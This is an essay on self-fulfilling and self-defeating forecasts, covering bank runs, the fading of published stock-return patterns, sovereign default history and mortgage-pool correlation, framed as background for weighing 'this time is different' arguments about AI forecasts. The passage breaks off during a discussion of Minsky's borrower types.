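# Claims of a new era in markets and in physical technology, and what they teach about AI forecasts

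## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Financial booms tend to come with a claim that past experience no longer applies because of something new, such as a technology, a method of spreading risk, or a government's supposed mastery of its debts. Such claims have a poor record in finance, and "this time is different" has become shorthand for the error. Sceptics now apply the phrase to forecasts about artificial intelligence, such as claims that AI systems will soon do most intellectual work, lift economic growth far above anything on record, or cause a catastrophe. They argue from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. Many people have announced a new era, they say, and most were wrong.

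One reply is that this record comes from markets, which are unusual because traders act on their beliefs about prices and their trades move those prices. Publishing a forecast about a reactor or a computer chip does not change how it behaves. Yudkowsky (2009) made the underlying argument in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, during the financial crisis, though he did not apply it to AI. He argued that projecting the past forward works for "falling apples and rising suns" and almost everything else, but fails in markets because other people can see the same past and have already acted on it.

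Set out in steps, the reply runs:

1. The poor record of novelty claims comes mainly from financial markets.
2. In markets, belief in a claim helps to defeat it, because traders act on the claim and their trades change prices.
3. In physical technology, belief in a forecast has no effect on the outcome.
4. A forecast about AI is a forecast about physical technology.
5. Therefore the record from markets is weak evidence about AI forecasts.

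Each of the first four steps could be false on its own. Step 2 fails for a crash in which borrowers owed more than they could repay, regardless of what anyone believed. Such a crash is an ordinary case of overconfidence, which also occurs outside markets. Step 3 fails wherever a forecast attracts the money or the engineers that make it come true. Step 4 looks safer for a forecast of what a program will be able to do than for a forecast of the revenue of the company selling it. The conclusion is also modest, because rejecting a piece of evidence against AI forecasts does not provide evidence for them.

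### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A reflexive prediction is one whose publication or acceptance changes the outcome it predicts. The standard example is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932, the Last National, whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens other depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for cases like this, in which an initially false belief provokes the behaviour that makes it true. In a footnote, he called the opposite pattern a "suicidal prophecy"; it is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy. He also noted that whoever started the rumour can point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along.

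*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) illustrates self-defeating forecasts with an example from 1960s philosophy journals. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and plant other crops instead, so the glut never happens.

A single line of algebra covers both cases:

outcome = a + b × published forecast

Here a is the outcome when no forecast is published, which the model represents as a forecast of zero. The response, b, is how much the outcome changes when the published forecast rises by one unit. It is positive in the bank example, negative in the wheat example, and zero when belief in the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

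Suppose that a, the chance of a wheat glut if nobody publishes a forecast, is 0.7, and that b is −0.4. If the economist correctly works out the 0.7 and publishes it, growers react and the chance falls to 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the published forecast is wrong. If the economist allows for the growers' reaction and publishes 0.5 instead, the chance becomes 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the forecast is correct even though the growers believed it and reacted to it. In general, the forecast that stays correct once published is a/(1 − b), provided b is not 1 and the result lies within the possible range.

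When b is positive, the same arithmetic shows that publishing a wrong forecast can make it accurate. Suppose a sound bank has a 0.1 chance of failing and b is 0.8. If an analyst publishes a forecast of 0.5, five times the original chance, the chance of failure rises to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, which matches the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, attributes the difference in sign to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be jammed, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a run.

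A correct public forecast is possible even when the outcome does not follow a straight line as the forecast changes. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved a general version of this result, and Herbert Simon proved one for elections. Suppose R(P) is the outcome when a forecaster publishes P. If R is bounded and continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then at least one forecast satisfies R(P) = P. A graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis makes this plausible. The two are equal along the diagonal. The curve cannot lie below the diagonal at the lowest possible forecast or above it at the highest, so an unbroken curve has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

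The proof shows that such a forecast exists, but to find it, as Palacio-Vera stresses, the forecaster has to know R, including how many people will believe the announcement. If only half the growers take any notice, b shrinks to −0.2 and the careful forecast of 0.5 leads to an outcome of 0.6.

Some situations also have no correct public forecast. If a candidate's supporters stay home whenever pollsters predict victory and turn out in force whenever pollsters predict defeat, neither prediction can come true. The outcome jumps over the diagonal, where it would match the forecast. Harel argues that jumps are common in practice. For example, shoppers may treat $40 as a different kind of price from $39.99, and vote shares in a town of ten voters can take only eleven values. When there is a jump, a correct forecast may not exist. Harel sees no hope of one when people react so inventively that nobody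 could have included the reaction in R beforehand, or when they deliberately try to prove the forecaster wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani had compared such deliberate attempts to a coin-matching game in which one player must show first, and thought them rare. Harel suspects that producers under price controls do this by deliberately creating shortages, but concedes that it would be hard to verify.

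Older definitions counted a prediction as reflexive only if publishing it flipped the prediction from true to false or the reverse. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, used an invented election to show that this is too strict. Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin, so Smith has a more than 99.9% chance of winning. A television analyst then predicts a Jones victory, and eighteen people who had not meant to vote decide to vote for Jones, whom they now expect to win. Jones now has a more than 99.9% chance of winning. The older definitions would exclude this case because all ten coins might still favour Smith, so the broadcast has not guaranteed a Jones victory. Kopec's weaker definition requires only that publication change the probability of the event, which in the model means that b differs from zero.

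It is hard to observe b directly because nobody sees what would have happened if the forecast had not been published. Harel therefore proposes a comparison over time. A theory is self-defeating if its predictions came true before people believed them and failed afterwards, and if the belief explains the reaction that made them fail. Anyone with good records can check when the predictions came true and when they failed, but it is harder to show that belief led to the failure, since much else can change between the two periods.

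Reflexivity also affects how much a successful forecast proves. Kopec gives an example with three voters, A, B and C, who each toss a fair coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst suspects that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, X has a 3/4 chance of winning if the suspicion is correct and a 1/4 chance if it is not. A win is three times as likely if the analyst is right about A, so it is decent evidence for the suspicion. Now suppose that hearing the prediction makes B vote for X. The probabilities become 1 and 1/2, so a win is only twice as likely if the analyst is right, and is weaker evidence. If publication guarantees the win, both probabilities are 1 and the win is no evidence at all. Kopec also constructs cases in which publication makes success stronger evidence, or even evidence against the hypothesis. Similarly, if an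 industry meets a target because everyone in it adopted the target, that does not show that the original reasoning was sound.

### Comets, asteroids and snow leopards

Step 3 of the reply is an old idea. Merton held that reflexive predictions occur only in human affairs: "Predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit." The financier George Soros makes the same distinction in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (2014). In his view, natural events unfold regardless of what observers think, whereas participants' thinking is one of the causes of social events.

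Harel gives a counterexample. A physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the prediction and invents something that can, and the asteroid misses. The forecast came from physics, but it still led to its own failure. Harel adds a case from zoology. Some decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped classing the species as endangered. This case is less clear, because the early forecasts may also have been too pessimistic. Together, the cases show that forecasts outside economics can be reflexive too, whenever someone who believes them can affect the outcome. The comet has b = 0 because nobody in 1948 could change its path.

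Soros supports this view when he concedes that knowledge of aerodynamics allowed people to build aeroplanes, though the aeroplanes did not change the laws of aerodynamics. Belief has no effect on the laws, but people acting on their beliefs change which machines exist. This matters for step 3 because most forecasts about technology concern what people will have built by a certain date. Only a few concern what the laws of nature permit, and b is automatically zero only for those. For the rest, b could be large or negligible, and we can tell which only from the history of the particular technology.

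### The coin and the price of the coin

Step 2 needs the same care. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, someone flips a coin of unknown bias nine times and gets nine heads. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads on the next flip as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which here is 10/11. Yudkowsky says that answer is fine in science but loses in finance, because if everyone else saw the nine heads too, "by now the odds are probably back to fifty-fifty".

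Taken literally, this is false, as a commenter on the essay objected, because onlookers' beliefs do not affect a coin. Yudkowsky then added a postscript calling the example a humorous exaggeration, in which "heads" stands for an excess return, a gain above the going rate for investments of the same risk. The commenter gave a clearer version, using a contract that pays $1 if the next flip comes up heads. At a price of 50 cents, a buyer can expect a profit of about 41 cents. But everybody has seen the nine heads, so buyers outbid one another until the contract costs about 91 cents and the expected profit is zero. Competition removes the profit from knowing the odds, but the coin still has a 10/11 chance of landing heads.

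Economists call this adjustment of a price to an expected event, before the event happens, pricing in. Paul Samuelson gave the general result in 1965, in a paper reprinted as Samuelson (2015), *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. Leaving aside interest and any reward for bearing risk, it comes to this:

E[ p(t+1) − p(t) | everything known at time t ] = 0

The expected change in the price, given present information, is zero. This can be true even when the event is predictable, as the coin example shows. After nine flips, all heads, a contract on the eleventh flip is priced at 10/11, or 90.9 cents. If the tenth flip is heads, Laplace's rule moves the price to 11/12, a rise of about three quarters of a cent. If it is tails, the price drops to 10/12, a fall of about seven and a half cents. The rise is ten times as likely as the fall and a tenth of the size, so the two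 cancel exactly, and a trader who knows the price will probably go up still has no reason to buy.

The theorem also allows a good deal of predictability. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, points out that the size of a price's swings can be quite forecastable even when its expected change is zero, and that real investors earn a predictable average reward for holding risky assets. Competition removes only the profit above that reward that remains after costs and that a trader could collect on a large scale.

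Step 2 is therefore true of one kind of claim and doubtful for others. "Buy this and you will beat the market" tends to fail once people believe it. "Sales of this machine will double" is a claim about an event, and traders pricing it in does not stop it from happening. Someone can be right about a technology and earn nothing from its shares, because the price already included the good news. In that case, the shares' poor performance would not be evidence against the technology.

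### Four feedbacks

Markets "react to beliefs" through at least four processes, which have different consequences for a forecast. The reply describes them as if they were one.

Pricing in leaves the event alone. With the event as the outcome, b is zero.

Trading on a pattern is more destructive to it, because the pattern consists only of prices. Yudkowsky's example is a pattern tied to the days of the week. Suppose share prices tend to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays. Traders who know this buy on Friday and sell on Monday, which raises the Friday price, lowers the Monday price and closes the gap. This is arbitrage in the broad sense, trading on a price difference or pattern, which tends to remove it. Finance researchers have good data on how completely it does so. There are theoretical reasons to expect some of the pattern to remain. Noguer i Alonso lists trading costs and limits on capital,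 and recalls a 1980 argument by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that some profit must remain to pay for research. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would stop reflecting all the information.

In a different process, the belief that danger has passed increases the danger, because people take more risk. If the share of loans that go bad is 9% minus half the published forecast, a forecast of 6% comes true, but a forecast of 2% leads lenders to relax their standards, and 8% of the loans fail. Yudkowsky argued that faith in pooled mortgages worked this way, though a commenter answered that the models of default had been wrong from the start and belief had changed nothing. As with the wheat, the outcome moves in the opposite direction from the forecast, but the growers' reaction spared them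 a glut, while the lenders' reaction causes losses. Operators of a machine with a good safety record can become careless in the same way, so step 3 can't rely on the distinction between markets and machines here.

The last feedback is what Soros calls reflexivity, in a narrower sense than the one used above. Share prices are supposed to reflect what companies will earn, but Soros argues that they can also change what companies earn, for instance when a firm issues new shares at an inflated price. Suppose a company has 100 shares, earns $100 a year, or $1 a share, and can earn 10% on any new money it invests. At a sensible price of $10, it must issue 100 new shares to raise $1,000. Earnings and the number of shares both double, so each share still earns $1. If enthusiasm has pushed the price to $40, the company can raise the same $1,000 with only 25 new shares. Each share then earns $200/125,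 or $1.60. Investors who overpaid because they expected growth see earnings per share rise, and may bid the price higher.

Soros wrote the loop as two equations, y = f(x) for how people's views depend on the situation and x = φ(y) for how the situation depends on their views. Kwong (2008), in *Mathematical analysis of Soros's theory of reflexivity*, worked out when such a loop settles down. Near a balance point, it settles if the product of the two functions' slopes there is less than 1 in size, and moves away if the product is greater than 1 in size. In the simple model, whether the loop settles depends on b. If the wheat economist's forecast each season is whatever happened the season before, starting from 0.7, the outcomes run 0.42, 0.53, 0.49, 0.51, and approach 0.5. If b were 1.5, each round would carry the outcome further from the balance point until it met some outside limit. Soros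 likewise holds that a self-reinforcing process cannot continue for ever, because views drift too far from the facts.

But by the time the price of such a company falls back, the company has spent the $1,000. If it spent the money on factories or laboratories, they are still standing, and some of them may work. This is how belief in a market can affect the physical world, and it is more relevant to step 3 than Harel's asteroid is. Even if a forecast about a machine has no direct effect on the machine, it may considerably affect investors' willingness to pay for building it.

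## Stock-return patterns after publication

Traders have good reason to act on a published strategy for beating the stock market, and they can do so within days. If learning about a pattern is enough to destroy it, the effect should be easy to find in stock returns. Finance journals have published hundreds of these strategies since the 1970s, and share prices are available for the years before and after each publication.

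A typical strategy ranks companies by a publicly available characteristic, such as how much their total assets grew last year. Companies whose assets grow fast have tended to give poor returns afterwards, so an investor buys the fifth of stocks with the slowest growth and sells short the fifth with the fastest. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, ideally at a lower price. Suppose that over the next month the first group rises by 1.5% and the second by 0.5%. The investor gains 1.5% on the first and loses 0.5% on the second, for a return of 1%, or 100 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). A market slump that lowered both groups' returns by the same amount would leave the difference at 1%. If the difference stays reliably above zero over many years, researchers call the characteristic a return predictor.

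### Before and after the journal appears

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies. They split each predictor's history into three periods: the years the original study covered, the gap between the end of its data and the journal's cover date (56 months on average), and the time from then to 2013.

The split helps to separate three explanations of why a predictor worked. If the researchers searched until they found a lucky pattern, the return should vanish as soon as their data end. If the return is a fair reward for holding risky stocks, publication should change nothing, since investors who avoid those stocks because of the risk will go on avoiding them. If the market had mispriced the stocks, the return should shrink once traders have read the paper.

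In the original samples, the average predictor earned 58.2 basis points a month. It earned 15.0 basis points (26%) less between the end of the sample and publication, and 33.7 basis points (58%) less after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 26 percentage points of the 58% fall to luck in the original data, and at least 32 to trading by people who had learned of the pattern. Trading may also explain some of the fall before publication, because working papers circulate before journals print them.

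In the linear model of the previous section, a is 74, the published forecast is 100 and the outcome is 42, so the response b is −0.32. If traders do respond linearly, a researcher who wanted the forecast to match the outcome should have published 74/1.32, or about 56.

McLean and Pontiff also found that, after publication, the number of shares traded in the relevant stocks rose by about 19% beyond the general growth in trading. Short selling shifted in the direction the papers recommended. In the original samples, the share of a company's stock sold short was 0.14 percentage points higher among the stocks to sell than among the stocks to buy, and after publication the difference was about 0.46 points. Before publication, a predictor's returns rose and fell with those of other unpublished predictors and had no relation to those of published ones. After publication, they moved with the returns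 of other published predictors and no longer with those of unpublished ones, as one would expect if the same funds were now trading all the published patterns. It is hard to see how luck in the original data could produce that change.

Trading became cheaper over these decades, which could have made all the patterns fade even if no journal had published them. To account for this, McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the others in the same month, which removes anything that affected all of them equally. Returns still fell by 53% after publication.

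The predictors with the highest original returns declined the most. In McLean and Pontiff's estimates, the extra loss came before publication. Between the end of the original sample and publication, a predictor that had earned 98 basis points lost about 21 more than one that had earned 58. After publication, each lost about another 17. McLean and Pontiff suggest that traders target the most profitable predictors, which is plausible, but lucky original results would produce the same pattern, and so would trading by early readers of the working papers.

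They also checked whether patterns last longer in stocks that are expensive to trade, such as those of small companies with erratic prices. Portfolios full of such stocks had higher returns after publication, but most of them had also had higher returns before it. Only one of the five measures of trading cost, the dollar value of trading in the stocks, was clearly related to how much returns fell. When a portfolio's stocks ranked ten percentile points higher on that measure, its monthly return fell by about 11 basis points more after publication. This is modest support for the idea that traders remove patterns where it is cheap to do so.

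### Patterns that no journal had printed

McLean and Pontiff lacked a set of similar patterns that nobody had published. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) made one in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* They had a computer take 242 quantities, nearly all from company accounts, and divide them and their yearly changes by one another. This gave about 29,000 ratios, chosen with no regard to economic sense. For each of some 200 published predictors, they kept the ratios that had also predicted returns over the original study's years, with a t-statistic above 2 in absolute value. A t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error, and chance alone produces one that large about once in twenty tries. Around 6,000 ratios passed for each predictor.

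The researchers scaled every predictor to earn 100 basis points a month during the original sample period. Afterwards, the published predictors earned an average of 53 basis points a month and the mined ratios earned 51. Both groups were measured in the same markets over the same years, so if publication had alerted traders, the published predictors should have faded faster. As a check, the researchers also mined portfolios built from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, and those earned about zero afterwards. So searching accounting data finds real patterns, and they fade at about the same rate whether or not they are published.

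The fall in returns seems to depend more on the calendar year than on the publication date. Chen and colleagues selected the twenty accounting items that had worked best between 1963 and 1980. The items' average return did not fall from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 it was only about 40% of its original level. Once they added an indicator for the years after 2004 to a regression on the published predictors, it accounted for a fall of about 60 points out of 100, and the end of the original sample no longer made any difference. One explanation in the literature is that the internet and better information technology made all such patterns easier to exploit. These findings are hard to reconcile with McLean and Pontiff's same-month comparison, although the tests differ. McLean and Pontiff date the fall from publication, while Chen and colleagues date it from the end of the sample and have about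 nine more years of data after 2004.

This weakens the part of the arbitrage explanation in which traders learn of patterns from journals. Traders may still have found the mined patterns themselves, since a hedge fund can buy the same accounting database and run the same search. Some of the mined ratios might also be near copies of published predictors, so that trading on one would reduce the returns on the other. But when Chen and colleagues dropped every ratio whose returns had a correlation above 0.1 with those of its published counterpart, the result barely changed.

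Another finding favours arbitrage. The original papers explained 36 of the published predictors as rewards for risk, in which case the returns should have lasted. Instead, these predictors lost about 71% of their return after the original sample, against 42% for the others. The difference between the groups is only marginally significant, but the fall in the risk group is not in doubt. One of these predictors used companies' real estate holdings and was supported by an elaborate mathematical model of why those holdings make companies riskier. It earned 1 basis point a month from 2005 to 2022. Most likely these patterns were mispricing all along, although the risks may have changed.

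### How much of it was luck?

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, replicated 72 strategies and found that the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility, fell by 43% after publication. To study which strategies faded most, they built four measures of how easily traders could exploit a strategy, mostly based on the size and liquidity of the companies involved. They built another six for the risk of overfitting, which means tuning a rule to accidents in the data. These included the number of arithmetic operations in the formula and how much the result depended on a handful of stocks.

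The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in decay, with later strategies fading more. Adding the overfitting measures brought this to 45%, and adding the arbitrage measures raised it only to 47%. These figures describe differences between strategies, so they are weak evidence about the average fall. If traders had removed exactly a third of the return from every published strategy, arbitrage would explain none of the variation. The year of publication could reflect either overfitting or arbitrage, because later researchers may have had to search harder for a result and later traders had more money and faster computers. Falck and colleagues conclude that both forces are at work.

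For a direct estimate of luck, one can start from the way journals select. They prefer striking results, and a striking result is usually part truth and part good fortune. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, write the reported t-statistic as t = θ + noise, where θ is the true average return in units of its standard error and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If θ varies across researchers' ideas around zero with standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the truth is

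E(θ | t) = (1 − 1/(1 + σ²)) × t

The published t-statistics imply a large σ. If no predictor really worked, it would take about 16,000 tries to get one t-statistic above 4, yet 74 of the 207 predictors in the collection exceed 4. The best fit is a σ of about 3, so the correction is 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%, which lowers a reported t-statistic of 4 to 3.6. More elaborate models from three separate teams give corrections of 10% to 15%.

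On these figures, luck accounts for about 12 percentage points of the long-run fall of 50%, and the other 38 are a real decline in the patterns' returns. The timing supports this, because the effect of luck should disappear within months of the end of the sample, whereas average returns fell for about a decade. They were down about 25% after three years, 40% after five and 50% after ten.

Traders who had learned of the patterns cannot be credited with all 38 points. Chen and Zimmermann cite work by Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts showing that the patterns were also much weaker in the decades before the original samples began, when the papers had not yet been written. Chen and Zimmermann suggest that the patterns may depend on small, illiquid stocks and on trading by uninformed private investors, and that earlier markets had less of both. That may well be right, and if so, a pattern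 can lose half its strength for reasons unrelated to how widely it is known.

Luck plays a far larger part in predicting the whole stock market than in predicting differences between stocks. Chen and Zimmermann report a re-examination of 21 variables that had seemed to forecast the market in real time. Only 10 of them even predicted returns in the same direction when other researchers repeated the work. Traders are unlikely to have caused the other 11 to fail, because those variables probably had little predictive power to begin with.

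### Why some profit survives

All of these studies find that a good part of the average return remains after publication. If traders compete away easy profits, why don't they eliminate the rest?

Traders will pay for research only if they can profit from it. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz therefore expected markets to settle at "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reflect only part of what informed traders know.

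As a made-up example, suppose a fund must spend $1 million a year on data and analysts to follow a pattern. The pattern is worth $5 million a year to a fund before anyone trades on it, and each fund that joins moves prices enough to reduce that value by $0.5 million for every fund. With eight funds trading, each earns $1 million and just covers its costs. A ninth would earn only $0.5 million, less than its costs, so it stays out, and the pattern keeps a fifth of its original strength. If the cost of research drops to $0.5 million, the ninth fund joins and the pattern shrinks to a tenth of its original strength. A general fall in costs would therefore weaken both published and unpublished patterns, and Chen and colleagues found roughly this weakening after 2004.

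Risk also holds traders back. Textbook arbitrage is riskless and needs no capital, but Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, pointed out that real arbitrage almost always needs capital, is usually risky, and is done by a small number of specialists with other people's money. A fund might pay $80 for a share worth $100, then see the price fall to $60. The share is now a better bargain, but the fund has lost a quarter of its clients' money, and the clients, who see only the loss, ask for the rest back. The fund has to sell at $60, which pushes the price down further. Shleifer and Vishny concluded that arbitrage can fail in extreme conditions, when prices are furthest from what the assets are worth. Some patterns also pay off too slowly, such as Noguer i Alonso's example of bets on cheap shares, which can lose money for longer than an investor can wait.

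The half of the return that remains after publication also overstates what investors could earn, because these studies measure returns before trading costs. Many of the original papers give tiny companies, whose shares are expensive to trade, the same weight as large ones. When Chen and Zimmermann left out the smallest stocks, the average return in the original samples fell by about 25%, and when they weighted companies by size it fell by roughly 35%.

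### Prices and companies

Estimates of b for published stock patterns range widely. McLean and Pontiff's figures imply −0.32. Chen and Zimmermann's would give −0.38, but only if belief caused all of the real decline. If the mined ratios show what would have happened without publication, b is about zero, although traders may still have reduced the returns of both groups by finding the patterns themselves. The middle of that range seems most likely, because the changes in short selling and in which predictors move together are hard to explain if nobody was reading the papers. Belief has its best chance of defeating a claim in this setting, because the traders are rich, quick and well informed, yet they took years to remove perhaps a third of the average return.

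Traders removed the pattern by changing share prices, and most of what a predictor measures about companies does not depend on the share price. Suppose a company's assets have grown fast, its shares will be worth $44 in a year, and investments of the same risk return 10%. Before anyone notices the pattern, enthusiastic buyers pay $44 for a share and earn nothing over the year. Once short sellers have read the research, they push today's price down to $40, so a buyer earns the ordinary 10% and the pattern disappears. The company still has the same factories and inventory, and its shares are still worth $44 at the end of the year. A lower share price could eventually affect the business, for example by making it more expensive to raise money through new shares, which is the feedback that Soros described. Apart from that, an analyst's forecast of the company's sales or inventory would have been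 just as accurate after publication as before.

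## Sovereign defaults and the US mortgage crisis

The warning against saying "this time is different" comes mainly from the history of governments defaulting on their debts and banks failing after lending booms. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff made the phrase famous by compiling an unusually long statistical record of these episodes. That record has little bearing on forecasts about machines if the hopeful claims in it failed because of how traders reacted, but the lesson could apply outside markets if people simply misjudged the danger.

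### Eight centuries of default

*This Time is Different* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2008) covers 66 countries that account for about 90% of world output. Its data on prices and coinage go back to the thirteenth century, and its account of defaults starts in 1340, when Edward III of England did not repay Italian lenders after a failed invasion of France. The data are most complete from 1800.

They count a government as in external default if it misses a payment of interest or principal on its foreign debt and lets any grace period run out, or if it reschedules the debt on terms worse for lenders than the original contract. A banking crisis begins when runs by depositors lead to the closure, merger or government takeover of at least one financial institution. It can also begin without runs, if an important institution closes, merges or needs large-scale government help and others follow. They treat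 inflation of 20% a year or more as a separate type of crisis, because it lets a government repay its debts in money that buys less.

By these definitions, governments went into external default 127 times between 1800 and 1945 and 169 times between 1946 and 2006. The median default lasted six years in the earlier period and three in the later one. Spain has defaulted thirteen times since the 1500s, more than any other country, and Greece has been in default for just over half of its years since independence. About a quarter of the 66 countries, including the United States, Canada and Thailand, have no external default on record. Defaults came in five waves, beginning with the Napoleonic Wars and ending with the debt crises of the 1980s and 1990s. At the worst points of the 1820s–1840s and the 1930s–1950s, nearly half of all countries were in default.

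Banking crises are harder to count, because historians have to decide how much trouble amounts to a crisis. Reinhart and Rogoff's list includes British crises in 1984 and 1995 that two other chronologies leave out. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) examines 1,109 country-years since 1950, where a country-year is one country observed for one year. By Reinhart and Rogoff's dates, a banking crisis began in 3.6% of them, or about 40. In *This Time Is Different*, a review of the book that Reinhart and Rogoff based on their data, Kliesen (2010) reports their view that some countries have outgrown default but none has outgrown banking crises.

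Waves of default are often decades apart. During the lulls, governments and lenders come to believe that better policies and more careful lending have ended the danger. Reinhart and Rogoff call this belief the "this time is different" syndrome and treat it as a cause of the next crisis, writing that the belief "is precisely why it usually isn't different".

One such claim was popular in early 2008, when Reinhart and Rogoff were writing. Many observers thought external default had become much less likely because governments in poorer countries had begun to borrow more from their own residents and less from foreigners. But the practice was old. In 1923, domestic debt made up 52% of Brazil's public debt and 63% of Peru's, and both countries defaulted on their foreign debt in 1931. Reinhart and Rogoff also warned against assuming that membership of the European Union would keep Greece from defaulting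 again, and in 2012 Greece made its private lenders accept heavy losses.

### Debt that has to be renewed

A government that borrows for short periods depends on its lenders' confidence, even if it could eventually repay everything. Suppose a government owes $100 billion at 4% interest and can pay its lenders $10 billion a year. It could clear the debt in about 13 years. But if every loan lasts only one year, it owes $104 billion in principal and interest at the end of the first year. It can pay only $10 billion of that, so it must borrow the other $94 billion again, which bankers call rolling over the debt.

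Now suppose lenders come to fear a 7% chance each year that they will lose everything. To earn 4% on average, they must charge about 12%, since 0.93 × 1.12 is about 1.04. Interest on $94 billion is then $11.3 billion, which is more than the government can spare, so the debt grows every year until lenders refuse to renew it. Their fear of a possible default has made an eventual default certain. If the government had instead borrowed for twenty years, with a twentieth of the debt due each year, it would owe $5 billion of principal and $4 billion of interest in the first year, and could pay both without borrowing again.

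This works like Merton's bank run, with the response b positive, because expecting a default makes one more likely. The belief that "this time is different" can also come true for a while, because as long as lenders hold it, they charge 4%, which the government can easily pay.

The low rate causes trouble if the government uses it to borrow more. At $100 billion, the debt grows out of control only if the interest rate passes 10%, which lenders would demand if they saw a 5% to 6% chance of losing everything. At $200 billion, the limit is 5%, which lenders would demand if they saw a chance of about 1%. Lenders' confidence therefore lowers the risk of default this year but can raise it ten years from now. Reinhart and Rogoff find that governments tend to borrow too much in good times, especially when their exports fetch high prices, and that they borrow again soon after a restructuring.

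The Latin American defaults of the 1820s fit this account. After a financial crisis in London in 1825, Peru defaulted in 1826, and holders of other Latin American bonds began to doubt that those governments would pay either. By 1828 every country in the region except Brazil had defaulted. Fear was one cause, but trade with Latin America had also collapsed, and governments had less revenue to pay with. Kliesen also reports from the book that more than half of the defaults by middle-income countries between 1970 and 2008 happened when the government's debt was below 60% of a year's national output, a level that richer countries often exceed without trouble. Lenders evidently look at more than the size of the debt, and Reinhart and Rogoff think that a country's history of default and inflation matters a great deal.

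### A pool of a hundred mortgages

The US mortgage crisis began with a different claim, that pooling home loans had made it safe to lend to people whom banks would once have turned away. In the years before 2008, American lenders sold many of their home loans to firms that combined them into pools and sold investors the right to the repayments. Any single borrower might stop paying, but in a large pool the share who stop should be fairly steady, so investors can allow for it in the price.

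Take a pool of 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default. The average number of defaults is 5. If the defaults are independent, so that one borrower's default says nothing about another's, the number of defaults follows the binomial distribution:

P(k defaults) = C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k loans out of 100. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2, so most pools have between 3 and 7 defaults. The chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million billion.

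Suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump in which each loan has a 32% chance of default, and a 90% chance of ordinary conditions in which each has a 2% chance. The average default rate is still 5%, because 0.1 × 32 + 0.9 × 2 = 5. But in a slump the pool would have about 32 defaults on average, so the overall chance of 30 or more rises to about 7%. This happens even though the loans are only weakly connected. The correlation between any two loans' defaults is 0.17, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always default together.

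The difference mattered even more because the firms usually cut each pool into slices. Suppose the holders of the bottom slice bear the losses from the first 20 defaults, and the holders of the top slice lose money only from the 21st. If defaults are independent, the top slice has about one chance in 50 million of any loss, and investors could reasonably consider it as safe as a government bond, but if a slump is possible, the chance is about one in ten.

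An analyst can easily miss the slump in past data. If each year has a 10% chance of a slump, the chance of ten years without one is 0.9^10, or 35%. An analyst with accurate records from ten calm years would see default rates of around 2% and no sign that borrowers default together, and would therefore underestimate the top slice's risk by a factor of millions.

### How belief in safety can create danger

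So far, the slump has had a 10% chance of happening whatever investors believe. Yudkowsky argued that investors' faith in pooling mortgages changed the odds. The economist Hyman Minsky had an older theory of how this could happen. As *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (Baron and Xiong, 2017) summarises it, long booms lead to optimism, optimism leads to more lending, and the lending eventually destabilises the economy.

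Minsky sorted borrowers by how they expect to repay. "Hedge" borrowers can pay interest and principal out of their income. "Speculative" borrowers can pay the interest but need to renew the loan. "Ponzi" borrowers cannot even pay the interest, and need the price of what they bought to rise enough that they can sell it or borrow more against it. He thought the mix shifts from hedge towards Ponzi as a boom goes on.

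This explains how the correlation between mortgage defaults could rise. Hedge borrowers default mostly because of illness, divorce or job loss, which usually affect one household at a time. Ponzi borrowers can avoid default while house prices rise, but many default together when prices stop rising. If lenders who trust in pooling replace hedge borrowers with Ponzi borrowers, the old records of independent defaults no longer describe the pool. The new loans also help push up house prices, which makes the lending look safer than it is.

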